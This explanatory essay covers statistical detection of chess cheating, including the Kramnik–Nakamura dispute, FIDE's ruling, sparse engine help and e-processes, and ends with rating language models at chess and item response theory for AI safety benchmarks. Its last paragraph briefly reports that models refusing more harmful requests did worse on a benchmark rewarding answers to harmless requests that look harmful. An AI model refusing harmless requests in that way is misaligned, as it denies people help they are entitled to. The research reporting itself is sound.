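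Whether a probability of 1% is suspicious depends on how many runs there were to choose from. Nakamura had played tens of thousands of games on Chess.com. Splitting 20,000 games into separate runs of 46 gives about 435 runs, and about four of them should be performances that occur 1% of the time.

The next table shows how often a player should win 45 games in a row, for different chances of winning each game.

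| Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning 45 games chosen in advance | Expected streaks of 45 or more wins in 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.2 |
| 85% | 1 in 1,500 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 115 | 17 |

By Elo's formula, a player rated about 300 points above their opponent has an expected score of 85%. Nakamura often played long series against much lower-rated opponents, so some streaks of this length were likely. The calculation is rough because it ignores draws and assumes the same chance in every game. A bad mood or a tired opponent can affect several games in a row, which makes long streaks more common.

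Chess.com's chief executive, Erik Allebest, asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to investigate. According to Rosenthal's *Statistics and the world of online chess drama*, Kramnik argued that the streaks were improbable enough to be suspicious. Rosenthal found them statistically normal, and Kramnik dismissed the finding.

Chess.com had an interest in the answer, so the later checks done for FIDE matter. They appear in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the ruling in a disciplinary case against Kramnik. Regan and Jeff Sonas endorsed Rosenthal's method. David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's games in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event for titled players.

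Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood the method, which looks for "overperforming streaks" and not winning streaks. The distinction is reasonable, since a much shorter run of wins against grandmasters might be more remarkable than 45 wins against beginners. But comparing the results with those the ratings predict already accounts for the opponents' strength.

In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Shiva Maharaj, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov combined the evidence of the streak with a prior assessment of cheating from Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, and estimated a 99.6% chance that Nakamura had not cheated. They said that Kramnik had committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

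The 99.6% chance of honest play depends heavily on the assumed base rate of cheating. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 would give this answer if a cheat were about 40 times as likely as an honest player to produce the streak. With the same factor of 40 and a base rate of 2%, the chance of honest play would be only about 55%. But 2% is an estimate for online players in general, and Nakamura was also ranked second in the world at blitz in person, where cheating is much harder. His ranking makes a low base rate more reasonable, and it also means he should win very often online without cheating.

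Maharaj and colleagues also criticised Nakamura for accusing Kramnik of cherry-picking. They argued that the weight of the evidence depends only on how probable the streak is under each explanation, not on how many other games Nakamura played. This holds for a streak chosen in advance, but Kramnik picked this one because it was extreme. The relevant probability is therefore that of finding at least one such streak anywhere in the record, which is much higher.

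### Carlo Metta and the top three moves

The same problems arose in Go soon after programs became stronger than people. In 2018 the organisers of an online European team championship ruled that the Italian amateur Carlo Metta had used the program Leela. Their main evidence was that, between moves 50 and 150 of one game, 98% of Metta's moves were among Leela's top three choices. Metta denied using the program, and supporters pointed out that a strong player would often choose one of its top three moves anyway. An appeals panel overturned the decision.

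About 50 of those 100 moves would have been Metta's, so 98% means 49 out of 50. How unusual this is depends on how often an honest player of the same strength would choose one of the top three moves in those positions:

- If the honest rate is 80%, the result occurs about once in 5,200 games.
- If it is 90%, the result occurs about once in 30 games.
- If it is 95%, the result occurs more than once in four games.

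The organisers therefore needed a good estimate of the honest rate in this game, because a difference of 10 percentage points changes the answer by a factor of more than 170. Games by other players of the same level could provide an average, but some games have many more obvious moves than others. Regan's model estimates this rate for each chess position, but nobody had an equally well-tested model for Go.

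The choice of game and range of moves also mattered. Leaving out the opening is sensible for the same reasons as in chess. But an investigator who compares several games and several ranges before settling on one can easily find a result that occurs once in 30 games.

### Kramnik's method

Kramnik targeted many players besides Nakamura. In May 2024, he published a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". He also publicly questioned the play or conduct of the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, a popular teacher and commentator who died in October 2025. Naroditsky denied cheating, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Chess federation suspends Kramnik for public cheating allegations against Daniel Naroditsky* notes, and Regan found no evidence of it in his Titled Tuesday games.

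Kramnik had himself faced an unsubstantiated accusation during the 2006 world championship match. According to World Chess, an online playing platform, FIDE's ethics commission sanctioned the accuser.

World Chess began publishing Kramnik's method in May 2026. It is not a neutral publisher, because Kramnik had helped it tune its own fair-play system. World Chess' *Kramnik Has Been Talking About Cheating For Years. Now Comes The Math* summarises the first part, in which Kramnik argues that analysts should judge fast online games against fast games played in person under supervision. He also claims that no player rated 2400 can perform at 2700 for forty games in a row without help.

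That claim is plausible if the rating is right. Over 40 games without draws between equal players, a performance rating has a standard deviation of about 55 points from chance alone, so a performance 300 points above the rating is more than five standard deviations out. But many online players have played few supervised blitz games, and their slow chess ratings may understate how well they play fast. If a player's real blitz strength is 2550, a performance of 2700 is 2.7 standard deviations above it. Over 4,000 games, or 100 separate runs of 40, that player would have about a 27% chance of at least one such run without cheating.

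In the second part, Kramnik objects to averages. As World Chess' *Vladimir Kramnik Publishes Part Two Of His Fair Play Detection Methodology* explains, a cheat who uses an engine only in critical games or positions can keep a normal overall accuracy. Kramnik compares this to a doctor who averages the temperatures of feverish and chilled patients and concludes that the ward is healthy. The proposed solution is to compare several measures with their own benchmarks:

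- accuracy with ten seconds or less on the clock
- the rate of blunders
- performance in worse positions
- the share of difficult moves the player finds

Kramnik is right that an average can hide occasional help, which Regan's test is also weak at detecting. He argues that a cheat can't keep every measure normal at once, but each extra measure also gives an honest player another chance to look suspicious. With 20 independent measures, about 37% of honest players would be at least two standard deviations above expectation on one or more.

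Kramnik also looks at a player's two most common levels of accuracy. In Carlsen's online blitz games, the two are close. For an unnamed player rated below 2600, one is typical of the world's top ten and the other of a weak grandmaster. Using an engine in some games could cause such a gap, but so could a mixture of strong and weak opponents, or of quiet and complicated games. Two charts can't show how often honest players have a similar gap. To find out, Kramnik would need to apply the measure to many players' supervised games and count the false alarms.

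The third part describes another unnamed player, this one rated below 2400. According to World Chess' *Kramnik Drops Part Three*, the player performed at about 2300 in the middlegame but did better than Carlsen in the endgame over more than a thousand moves. That is a reasonable sample, and the pattern deserves investigation. But weaker opponents may have left this player with simpler endgames than Carlsen's. The pattern is also weaker evidence if Kramnik examined many players and phases of the game before finding this case.

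Critics call this cherry-picking. Kramnik replies that ordinary statistics assumes clean data, whereas an investigator can't assume that any online game was honest, so isolating the suspicious stretches is the only method that works. Isolating them is a good way to find players to investigate, but the analysis must still account for how the stretches were selected, because a search will find suspicious stretches in honest data too. One remedy is to use the selected games only to identify a suspect, and then test that player's later games by a rule fixed in advance.

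### FIDE's ruling

In November 2025, FIDE's management board filed a complaint about public statements Kramnik had made since 2023. FIDE's Fair Play Commission added its own complaint in December and asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

Kramnik argued that publishing accurate statistics is not an accusation, and that his posts were requests for an investigation that FIDE and Chess.com had refused to carry out. He said "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event, not about particular players. He denied having accused Navara of cheating, and said that in his dispute with Naroditsky he was defending himself against repeated insults. One of his questions to Naroditsky was a technical one about how an engine on a second monitor could follow a game in real time. Kramnik also accused the experts of bias and said that nobody could replicate their work.

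The complainants argued that Kramnik implied guilt while avoiding responsibility for the accusation by naming players beside unexplained figures and telling readers to draw their own conclusions. Navara had described severe psychological distress after Kramnik's posts. The experts said accuracy scores and performance ratings were unreliable as proof of misconduct, and Regan and Sonas said Kramnik had not disclosed the data or methods needed to check his claims.

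On 3 July 2026, a three-member panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended for a three-year probationary period, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. The panel unanimously found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of other charges, including unjustified accusations and reckless accusations of cheating. The panel dismissed three charges, including one of causing reputational harm.

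The panel left open whether the method works. The experts could examine only fragments of it, and Kramnik refused to answer the commission's questions, so their report could not prove it unreliable. FIDE says in its summary that the findings concern how Kramnik made the allegations and how they affected other people. The majority still held that nobody had scientifically validated the method and that it was an inadequate basis for publicly linking named players to cheating. These positions are compatible because a test that nobody has shown to be wrong may still have an unknown false-positive rate.

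The majority held that the rules forbid false or unjustified accusations, so an accusation can break them even if the player did cheat. It also held that general concern about online cheating is not a reason to accuse a particular person. The base rate supports this, since if 2% of players cheat, a player about whom nothing else is known is 98% likely to be honest. The majority said that even if Kramnik's figures justified a private inquiry, they did not justify public accusations.

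The panel's chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges. Arfa argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, even if it leads others to speculate, and thought that Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion because leading players such as Fabiano Caruana had publicly complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday. Caruana's complaint supports a higher base rate of cheating in the event, but it is not evidence against any particular player.

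The panel also noted that the people who run the other detection systems, including Regan's, don't publish results for named players. This limits the harm from false positives, which every system produces. If 500 players enter a weekly event, they produce 26,000 performances a year, and about 35 performances by honest players will have a z-score of at least 3. A private screening report gives officials a reason to look more closely at those players, while a public list would damage their reputations before anyone had checked.

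Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which set the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He has also sued FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000 in damages. No decision on the appeal had been reported by 5 December.

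## Help on only a few moves

Regan had already conceded Kramnik's complaint that averages hide occasional help. In ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*, he writes that "one-move helps won't show up" in the statistical analyses, although cheating on nearly every move does. Cheats who get help on only one or two moves per game are probably the main group that the tests miss, since a careful cheat has good reason to use as little help as possible.

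Suppose a player gets one engine move in each game of a nine-game tournament, always in a position where they would have found that move only 20% of the time. Each helped move adds 0.8 matches on average, so the nine together add 7.2. With 30 graded moves per game and an honest match rate of 52%, the total number of matches has a standard deviation of 8.2. After the usual reduction for linked moves, the help raises the player's expected z-score by only about 0.8. Two helped moves per game raise it by about 1.5, and even five raise it by only 3.8.

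Cheating in a single game is also hard to detect from a player's overall match rate. A reader of the blog post *Cheating at Chess* (2022) described a player who matches the engine on every move of one game and on half the moves of the other eight. The overall rate is less than 56%, which gives a z-score of about 1.6.

More games would reveal the help if the player's rating stayed the same. With one helped move per game, the expected z-score would reach 4 after about 245 games. But the help also earns the player more points, so the rating rises and the model predicts better moves. If the rating rises by 140 points, the model predicts about 0.7 more matches per game, which is most of the 0.8 that the help adds.

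Testing only the suspicious games can help. Regan ran an early version of the model on 71 moves from four of nine games by the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller, whose accomplices had sent him engine moves, and got a z-score well above 2.5. That score is strong evidence only if investigators chose the four games for reasons other than the quality of the moves. The sample was also small. Regan prefers at least 200 positions, according to Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, though the analysis can run on as few as 20.

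### What one engine move is worth

How much sparse help matters depends partly on how much the cheat gains from it. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the gain in games between two copies of Stockfish, both set to an Elo rating of 1500. A third copy, set to 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Each average comes from a million games, so chance errors are tiny. The last column converts the scores with Elo's formula.

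| Help for White in each game | White's average score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One random move | 0.512 | −2 |
| Five random moves | 0.585 | 49 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 | 141 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 | 255 |

Helping the weak engine on one random move gained nothing, presumably because most positions don't decide the game or because the engine would have played a good enough move anyway. Help on one well-chosen move gained nearly three times as much as help on five random ones. Even a simpler way of choosing when to help gave an average score of 0.656 with one move and 0.838 with three.

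In a comment on *Cheating at Chess*, Regan agreed with Viswanathan Anand that, for human players, one bit of useful information at a critical moment in each game is worth about 150 Elo points. This is close to Keren's 141, but that may be a coincidence, because the two figures concern different players and different kinds of help. Regan was answering a reader who argued that elite players need only a signal that the position is critical, and can then often find the move themselves. Such a signal would be even harder to detect than an engine move.

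### Why people may gain less

People are worse than the engines in the experiment at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engines with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 who had reached equally good positions. When White's expected score at move 30 was 0.75, the engines went on to average 0.81 and the people 0.64. Across all the positions compared, people scored about 0.08 less than the engines. Keren therefore lowers the estimate for one well-chosen move from 0.71 to 0.63. The lower figure corresponds to a gain of about 80 Elo points.

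That correction may be too small, because the gap between engines and people was widest for large advantages late in the game, and successful help tends to produce large advantages. The comparison is also rough because Lichess ratings and Stockfish settings use different scales, so 1500 on one does not equal 1500 on the other.

A weakened engine also makes different mistakes from a person. Stockfish plays at 1500 by sometimes choosing inferior moves at random, so it may well find the right follow-up to a move it would not have chosen, while a person may not understand the move at all. The helper in Keren's experiment could also run the weak engine to see what it was likely to play next, which an accomplice can't do with a human player.

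Two small experiments with people suggest further losses. In one, David Smerdon's tournament, some players received engine moves at critical moments and did worse on the moves they chose themselves. According to PedroPinhata, Smerdon said on the C-Squared podcast that these players were distracted and felt a little guilty, and he questioned whether a few suggestions per game would gain a player many rating points in practice. But the tournament had only eight players, and an experienced cheat might be calmer.

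*Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, by Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, describes an experiment with 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500, who played games of 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. One group could consult an engine throughout. Another could ask three times per game for the best move and the engine's evaluation. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* reports that players with unlimited help won every game except one draw. Those with three consultations felt the help gave them no sizable advantage. They found the moves "confusing" without the follow-up and generally preferred the evaluations. They also thought they would use the help much better after 200 or 300 games of practice. These are the players' impressions, and the post gives no scores for this group.

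Some players might reject good advice. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) let tournament players revise their evaluations of positions after advice from another player, and found that they ignored too much of it. Players may be more willing to follow an engine. In the Spanish experiment, one player misheard the engine's move, doubted it aloud and played it anyway.

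An opponent's suspicion can add to a cheat's advantage. Players in Smerdon's tournament who thought they had faced a cheat played worse in that game and for the rest of the event. Nobody has yet measured how much human players gain overall from help on a few moves. Even a gain of 80 Elo points would raise a player's expected score against equal opponents from 50 points in 100 games to about 61.

### Why totals ignore where the good moves fell

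Goldowsky compares cheating at chess with cheating in an exam, where examiners could catch someone by checking the answers to a few questions they know are hard. A total over all moves doesn't separate the hard moves from the rest.

Suppose a player faces one easy position, where an honest player matches the engine 90% of the time, and one hard position, where the rate is 10%. The model's expected total is one match. A player who matches only in the easy position and a player who matches only in the hard one therefore both have a z-score of 0. But an honest player has an 81% chance of producing the first record and a 1% chance of producing the second.

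Turk and Polson prove a general version of this. They keep a game's positions fixed and shuffle the player's results among them, so that a good move in an easy position becomes a good move in a hard one. The average centipawn loss, the match rate and Regan's z-score stay the same, because none of them depends on which result belongs to which position. A cheat could therefore use an engine in hard positions, play slightly worse than usual in easy ones, and keep all three measures normal.

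A cheat who hid the help by keeping their total centipawn loss unchanged would lose most of the benefit, because they would still give away as much over the game as before. They could gain only by shifting their errors to positions where errors matter less, such as those that are already won. Help that wins many more games will usually lower the average loss, so a measure of total loss can detect it.

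The proof also doesn't show that a test must look at the order of the moves. An analyst could count matches only in hard positions, or give those matches more weight, using the probabilities that Regan's model already supplies. In the example with two positions, either method would tell the players apart.

### The signed area

Turk and Polson's remedy does use order. For each of the player's moves, they record the difficulty of the position, c, and the quality of the move, q, which is higher when the centipawn loss is lower. They then compute

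A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

where t numbers the player's moves. If the analyst plots difficulty against quality and joins the points in order, A is the area that the path encloses. It is positive when the path circles in one direction and negative when it circles in the other. Mathematicians call it the Lévy area.

Suppose only the third of five positions is hard, so c is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the player makes one unusually good move, so q is 1 for that move and 0 for the rest. If the good move is the fourth, just after the hard position, A is +0.5. If it is the second, just before the hard position, A is −0.5. If it is the third, played in the hard position, A is 0.

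The statistic thus grows when changes in accuracy lag behind changes in difficulty. Turk and Polson assume that an honest player's moves get worse as soon as positions become hard, so the path runs back and forth and encloses little area. They assume that a helped player's moves get better one move after a hard position, so the path loops and encloses more. In their simulated games, the average area was −0.01 for honest players and 0.21 for players with a moderate amount of help. The standard deviation was about 0.40 in both groups, so a single game is weak evidence of whether a player had help.

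### Adding up evidence after every game

An e-process lets officials check a player after every game without raising the false-alarm rate. It measures the evidence of cheating as the money of a gambler who bets that the player is cheating. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes all the money on each game. The total shrinks after an ordinary game and grows after an unusual one.

Turk and Polson compute six signed areas for each game, one for every pair among difficulty, quality, move number and the running count of engine matches. They measure how far these lie from the averages in 800 honest games, allowing for normal variation, and find the share p of honest games that are at least as unusual. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

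f(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

A typical game (p = 0.5) has a factor of 0.64, while a game as unusual as the top 1% of honest games (p = 0.01) has a factor of 4.45. The average factor for an honest player is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If the player is honest, the chance that the running total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 1%, officials who flag a player when the total reaches 100 have at most a 1% chance of flagging an honest one, however often they check. This holds because a gambler with more than a 1% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 could plan to stop at 100 and expect to finish with more than 1 unit, which is impossible at fair odds.

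The table follows one simulated player with heavy help.

| Game | Share of honest games at least as unusual | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
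| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |

The total passes 100 in game 10. All the evidence of cheating comes from games 4 and 10, and the factors for the other eight games multiply to about 0.55, which slightly favours honesty. Games 4 and 10 each have a factor of 17.75, which the formula gives when p is 1/801, so both were apparently more unusual than all 800 honest games in the reference set. No game can have a larger factor with a reference set of that size, so even the most blatant cheat can't reach 100 in a single game.

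The guarantee depends on the reference games representing the player's current honest play. It also covers only one player at a time, although Turk and Polson say that officials can monitor any number of players without a correction. Among 10,000 honest players, a threshold of 100 allows up to 100 false flags on average, another case of the look-elsewhere effect. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, officials would need a threshold of 200,000. Detecting heavy help would then take about 39 games by Turk and Polson's formula, compared with 15 at a threshold of 100.

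A long honest record also delays detection. In the simulation, 60 honest games typically reduce the running total from 1 to about one 40-millionth. If the player then starts cheating heavily, the total would take about 70 more games to reach 100. Officials can avoid this by resetting the total to 1 for each event, but every reset allows another 1% chance of a false alarm.

### How much help the test detects

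Turk and Polson vary the strength of the help on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure single-game discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen helped game looks more unusual than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5. Discrimination rises from 0.53 at strength 0.15 to 0.71 at strength 0.7. Within 60 games, the e-process flagged 0.8% of players with help of strength 0.15, 46% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.7. It flagged none of 400 honest players.

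A more practical experiment simulates a 40-game match in which the cheat gets help on a fixed number of the 40 moves in each game. The test has almost no chance of flagging a cheat who gets help on five or fewer moves per game. Its power, the probability that it flags the cheat, is 0.15 with eight helped moves per game, 0.79 with 12 and 1.00 with 20.

In Keren's experiment, help on one or two moves per game was enough for a large gain, so the signed area doesn't solve the problem of sparse help. An ordinary total may even do better. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, five helped moves per game over 40 games would give an expected z-score of about 8 if the player's rating stayed the same and they played their other moves normally. The signed area is useful mainly against a cheat who deliberately keeps the totals normal.

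Turk and Polson's own comparison supports this. In it, one cheat gets a little help on every move, and another's good moves are rearranged to fall where the signed area is sensitive, with all totals unchanged. The table gives single-game discrimination.

| Cheat | Test based on totals | Test based on order | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Same totals, different positions | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

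Each test misses the kind of cheat that the other detects, and Turk and Polson recommend using both. The 0.95 figure may be optimistic, because when they created the same kind of cheat from simulated games at Magnus Carlsen's level, discrimination was only 0.75, and the e-process detected 61% of the cheats over 40 games.

### Whether real cheats would leave this pattern

All of these results come from simulated games, and the simulation contains the pattern that the test looks for. It generates the quality of each move from

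qₜ = −(1 − θ)cₜ + 1.4θcₜ₋₁ + random noise

where θ is the strength of the help. The first term makes honest moves worse in hard positions. The second makes helped moves better one move after a hard position. The experiments therefore show that the signed area can find this delay when it exists, but they are no evidence that real cheating produces it.

There is good reason to doubt that help lags behind the hard positions, because a cheat who asks about a hard position receives a move for that position and plays it there. In the earlier example with five moves, help timed this way adds nothing to the signed area. A delay could still occur if an accomplice notices the danger one move late, or keeps sending moves until the position is calm again.

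One of the other five areas might catch help that arrives on time, because it pairs difficulty with the running count of engine matches, which rises as soon as the player makes a match. But the experiments barely test this. Using only the area for difficulty and quality lowered single-game discrimination from 0.624 to 0.619, so the other five contributed almost nothing.

Honest players might also show the delay. Someone who calculates a long combination in a difficult position may play the next few moves perfectly because they have already worked them out. Comparing the game with reference games by the same player, where they exist, would account for this habit.

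The simulated quality is also unrealistic because it has no upper limit. In real chess, centipawn loss can't fall below zero, and honest players already lose almost nothing on easy moves. An engine can make a player's hard moves as good as the easy ones, but hardly better, so the real pattern should be weaker than one in which quality keeps rising with difficulty.

The simulations of famous players have similar problems. Stronger players should match the engine more often, but the simulated Carlsen matches it on 47% of moves and a simulated Awonder Liang, rated about 145 points lower, matches it on 49%. Regan's figure for a player rated 2800 is 61%. The test also flagged none of 400 simulated players modelled on Hikaru Nakamura, but these were simulated without cheating, so the result is not evidence about Nakamura's real games.

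Von Hippel and Smerdon could use Smerdon's tournament to check the delay, because they know when they sent each engine move and can see whether the player followed it. With 56 games they could look for unusually good moves in the hard positions and one move later, but they would need far more games to measure the test's power. Turk and Polson propose adding games with known help to public databases for this purpose.

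### What passing the test means

Turk and Polson warn that it "would be a serious misuse" to report a player as innocent because the running total never reached the threshold. Suppose that 2% of players cheat and all of them get help on 12 moves per game. If a player finishes a 40-game match without being flagged, the chance that they are cheating falls from 2% to about 0.4%. If the cheaters instead get help on five or fewer moves per game, the test flags them hardly more often than it flags honest players, and the chance stays close to 2%.

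A running total near zero doesn't help the player's case much either. It means the bets against honesty lost money, which also happens when a cheat gets too little help to make the games look unusual. Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP takes the same practical view of Regan's own test: the statistical case ends if help on a few critical moves leaves the score insignificant. Officials who clear a player can say at most how much help the test would probably have caught. In Turk and Polson's simulation, that amount is about 12 moves in every game, while two were enough to raise the average score in Keren's games to 0.82.

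## Rating language models decision by decision

Chess analysts can rate a player from their moves because they have many separate decisions to grade, a reference judge stronger than the player, and a large population of rated people to calibrate the scale. Most tests of AI systems also provide plenty of decisions, but a strong judge is harder to find, and outside games there is usually no rated population. Chess is the easiest place to try the method on language models because the engines and the rating scale already exist.

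### Results and moves from the same models

*LLM CHESS* measured both. Each model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning lost 72% of their games by giving unusable replies or attempting illegal moves. The best models then played the engine Dragon 1 at levels equivalent to Chess.com ratings of 250 to 1375. The model's rating is the one at which its expected total score equals its actual score, and the standard error is

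SE = 1 / √(Σ E(1 − E) × (ln 10 / 400)²)

where E is the expected score in each game. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting for reasoning effort, came out at 758, compared with an average of 611 for Chess.com users. The table compares its scores with those that Elo's formula predicts for a player rated 758, after the paper's 35-point allowance for playing Black.

| Engine's rating | Games | o3's score | Predicted score |
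|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 33 | 82% | 94% |
| 375 | 33 | 73% | 88% |
| 500 | 33 | 76% | 78% |
| 625 | 33 | 68% | 64% |
| 750 | 32 | 72% | 46% |
| 1375 | 33 | 3% | 2% |

The fit is poor, since the games against the weakest level alone would give o3 a rating of about 546 and those against the 750 level about 948. One reason may be that *LLM CHESS* counted a timeout as a loss, so o3 could lose some games even against a very weak engine. The engine's levels may also be closer in strength than their labels suggest. Grok 3 Mini's score fell only from 52% to 25% between the 250 and 750 levels, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points instead of 500. Timeouts probably don't explain this, because they were common only with OpenAI's models.

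Language models have improved a lot since then. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested several of them along with their own system, QUEEN, a small language model connected to a chess engine's neural network. Each system played 32 games. If every game were against an equal opponent, E would be 0.5 and each game would add 0.25 × (ln 10/400)², or 0.00000828, to the sum. The total would be 0.000265 and the standard error about 61 Elo points, for a 95% range of 120 points either way. Draws would narrow this range somewhat.

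The real games were less informative because the eight opponents were rated from 1978 to 2865. GPT-5.6-Sol, rated 2071, has an expected score of about 1% against the strongest opponent. Its four games against that opponent together provide less than a fifth of the information in a single even game. The standard errors in this table come from applying the formula to the actual opponents. A move is sound if it lowers the expected win rate by less than 10 points.

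| System | Rating from 32 games | Standard error | Sound moves in 1,000 ordinary positions | Sound moves in 1,000 tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 83 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89 | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 90 | 86.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 114 | 73.6% | 53.5% |
| C1-4B | 514 | – | 38.8% | 43.2% |

QUEEN's lead is much too large to be due to chance. The 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol is about one standard error of the difference, so the games don't establish which is stronger.

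Grading the moves of those games would probably have helped. At 40 moves per game, 32 games contain about 1,300 moves by each system. Regan and Biswas computed an IPR from 1,343 moves of the 1986 world championship match, and its corrected 95% range implies a standard error of about 53 points. Leaving out the openings would leave about 1,000 moves and raise the error to about 60 points. That is no better than the error from the results of 32 even games, but clearly better than the 83 to 114 points from the results of these uneven ones. The comparison assumes that a language model's moves are as consistent in quality as those of Karpov and Kasparov.

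Grading individual moves can show differences between systems that ratings don't show clearly. Sol and Luna's ratings differ by 249 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance, but their rates of sound moves in ordinary positions differ by 7.5 standard errors. Graded moves also distinguish systems that lose every game. C1-4B lost every game, so no finite rating fits its results, and its rating of 514 is only a stand-in. Two stripped-down versions of QUEEN have the same rating, but they found sound moves in 9.7% and 1.3% of the puzzles, compared with 43.2% for C1-4B.

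### Whether a human scale fits a language model

Converting graded moves into an Elo rating assumes that the player makes the kinds of mistakes people make. Regan and Biswas intended their model to cover fallible software as well as people, but no published study seems to have tested whether the human calibration holds for language models. A researcher could test this by having a language model play several hundred games against rated people and comparing its IPR with its rating from results. The researcher could also check whether Regan and Biswas's model predicts the language model's mixture of small errors and blunders.

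Illegal moves are hard to score because they have no centipawn loss, and Regan and Haworth's formula assigns probabilities only to legal moves. If the analyst ignores illegal attempts, a language model that makes many of them gets too high a rating. Any fixed penalty would be arbitrary, because the human data contain almost no illegal moves to calibrate it on.

The sizes of the errors may differ too. Against the random opponent, o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4.2% of its moves and made the smaller errors that *LLM CHESS* calls mistakes on only 1.1%. A player who sees the board well but occasionally gives away a queen would produce this pattern. However, the blunder category has no upper limit, and the paper has no human games against the same opponent. o4-mini also chose the top move only 19.5% of the time, half the rate Regan expects from a person rated 1400. This may mean little,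 because a random opponent soon has a lost position, and dozens of moves then win against it.

The difficulty of a position can also depend on how the tester presents it. When the prompt included the earlier moves of the game, the blunder rate of o4-mini at low effort fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. The engine's values for a position hardly ever depend on the moves that led to it, so Regan and Haworth's model would estimate very different strengths for o4-mini with and without those moves in the prompt.

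In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees, which leaves each position's value essentially unchanged, and had six language models score each position before and after. Even the most consistent model's two scores were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal. Regan and Haworth's formula gives the same probabilities whenever the values are the same, so it can't represent a player like this. However, the study tested evaluations, not moves, and newer models may do better.

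### Item response theory

Most AI tests consist of questions with right and wrong answers. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that estimate a test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from those answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a version with two parameters per question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply P rises around that point. Elo's formula is the same curve, with the opponent as the question and the opponent's rating as its difficulty. Elo uses the same a for every game, so one unit of θ (with a at 1) equals about 174 Elo points.

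Suppose a system gets an easy question (b = −1, a = 1) and a medium one (b = 0, a = 1) right, but gets a hard one (b = 1, a = 2) wrong. The table gives the probability of each outcome at different levels of ability.

| Ability | Easy right | Medium right | Hard wrong | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 27% | 98% | 13% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 88% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 73% | 37% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 32% |
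| 2 | 95% | 88% | 12% | 10% |

The estimated ability is about 0.5, the value at which the answers are most probable. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three questions, and abilities of 0 and 1 fit the answers almost as well.

A question provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about ability. A question with a discrimination of 2 that the system answers correctly half the time provides 1 unit, while one with a discrimination of 1 that it answers correctly 98% of the time provides about 0.02. For the same reason, games against much weaker or stronger opponents reveal little about a player's skill. Choosing informative questions also allows much shorter tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks totaling about 5,000 prompts. For several of the benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen to suit each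 model were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%.

They calibrated on few models compared with educational testing, which often has thousands of test takers. When they used half the models to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts in a benchmark called AdvBench, those prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. The loss was mostly due to selecting prompts that had looked discriminating by luck, another look-elsewhere effect. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%.

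A single number also described these models badly. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between them, and three explained 77%. "Ability" here partly means a tendency to refuse, so more of it isn't always better. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

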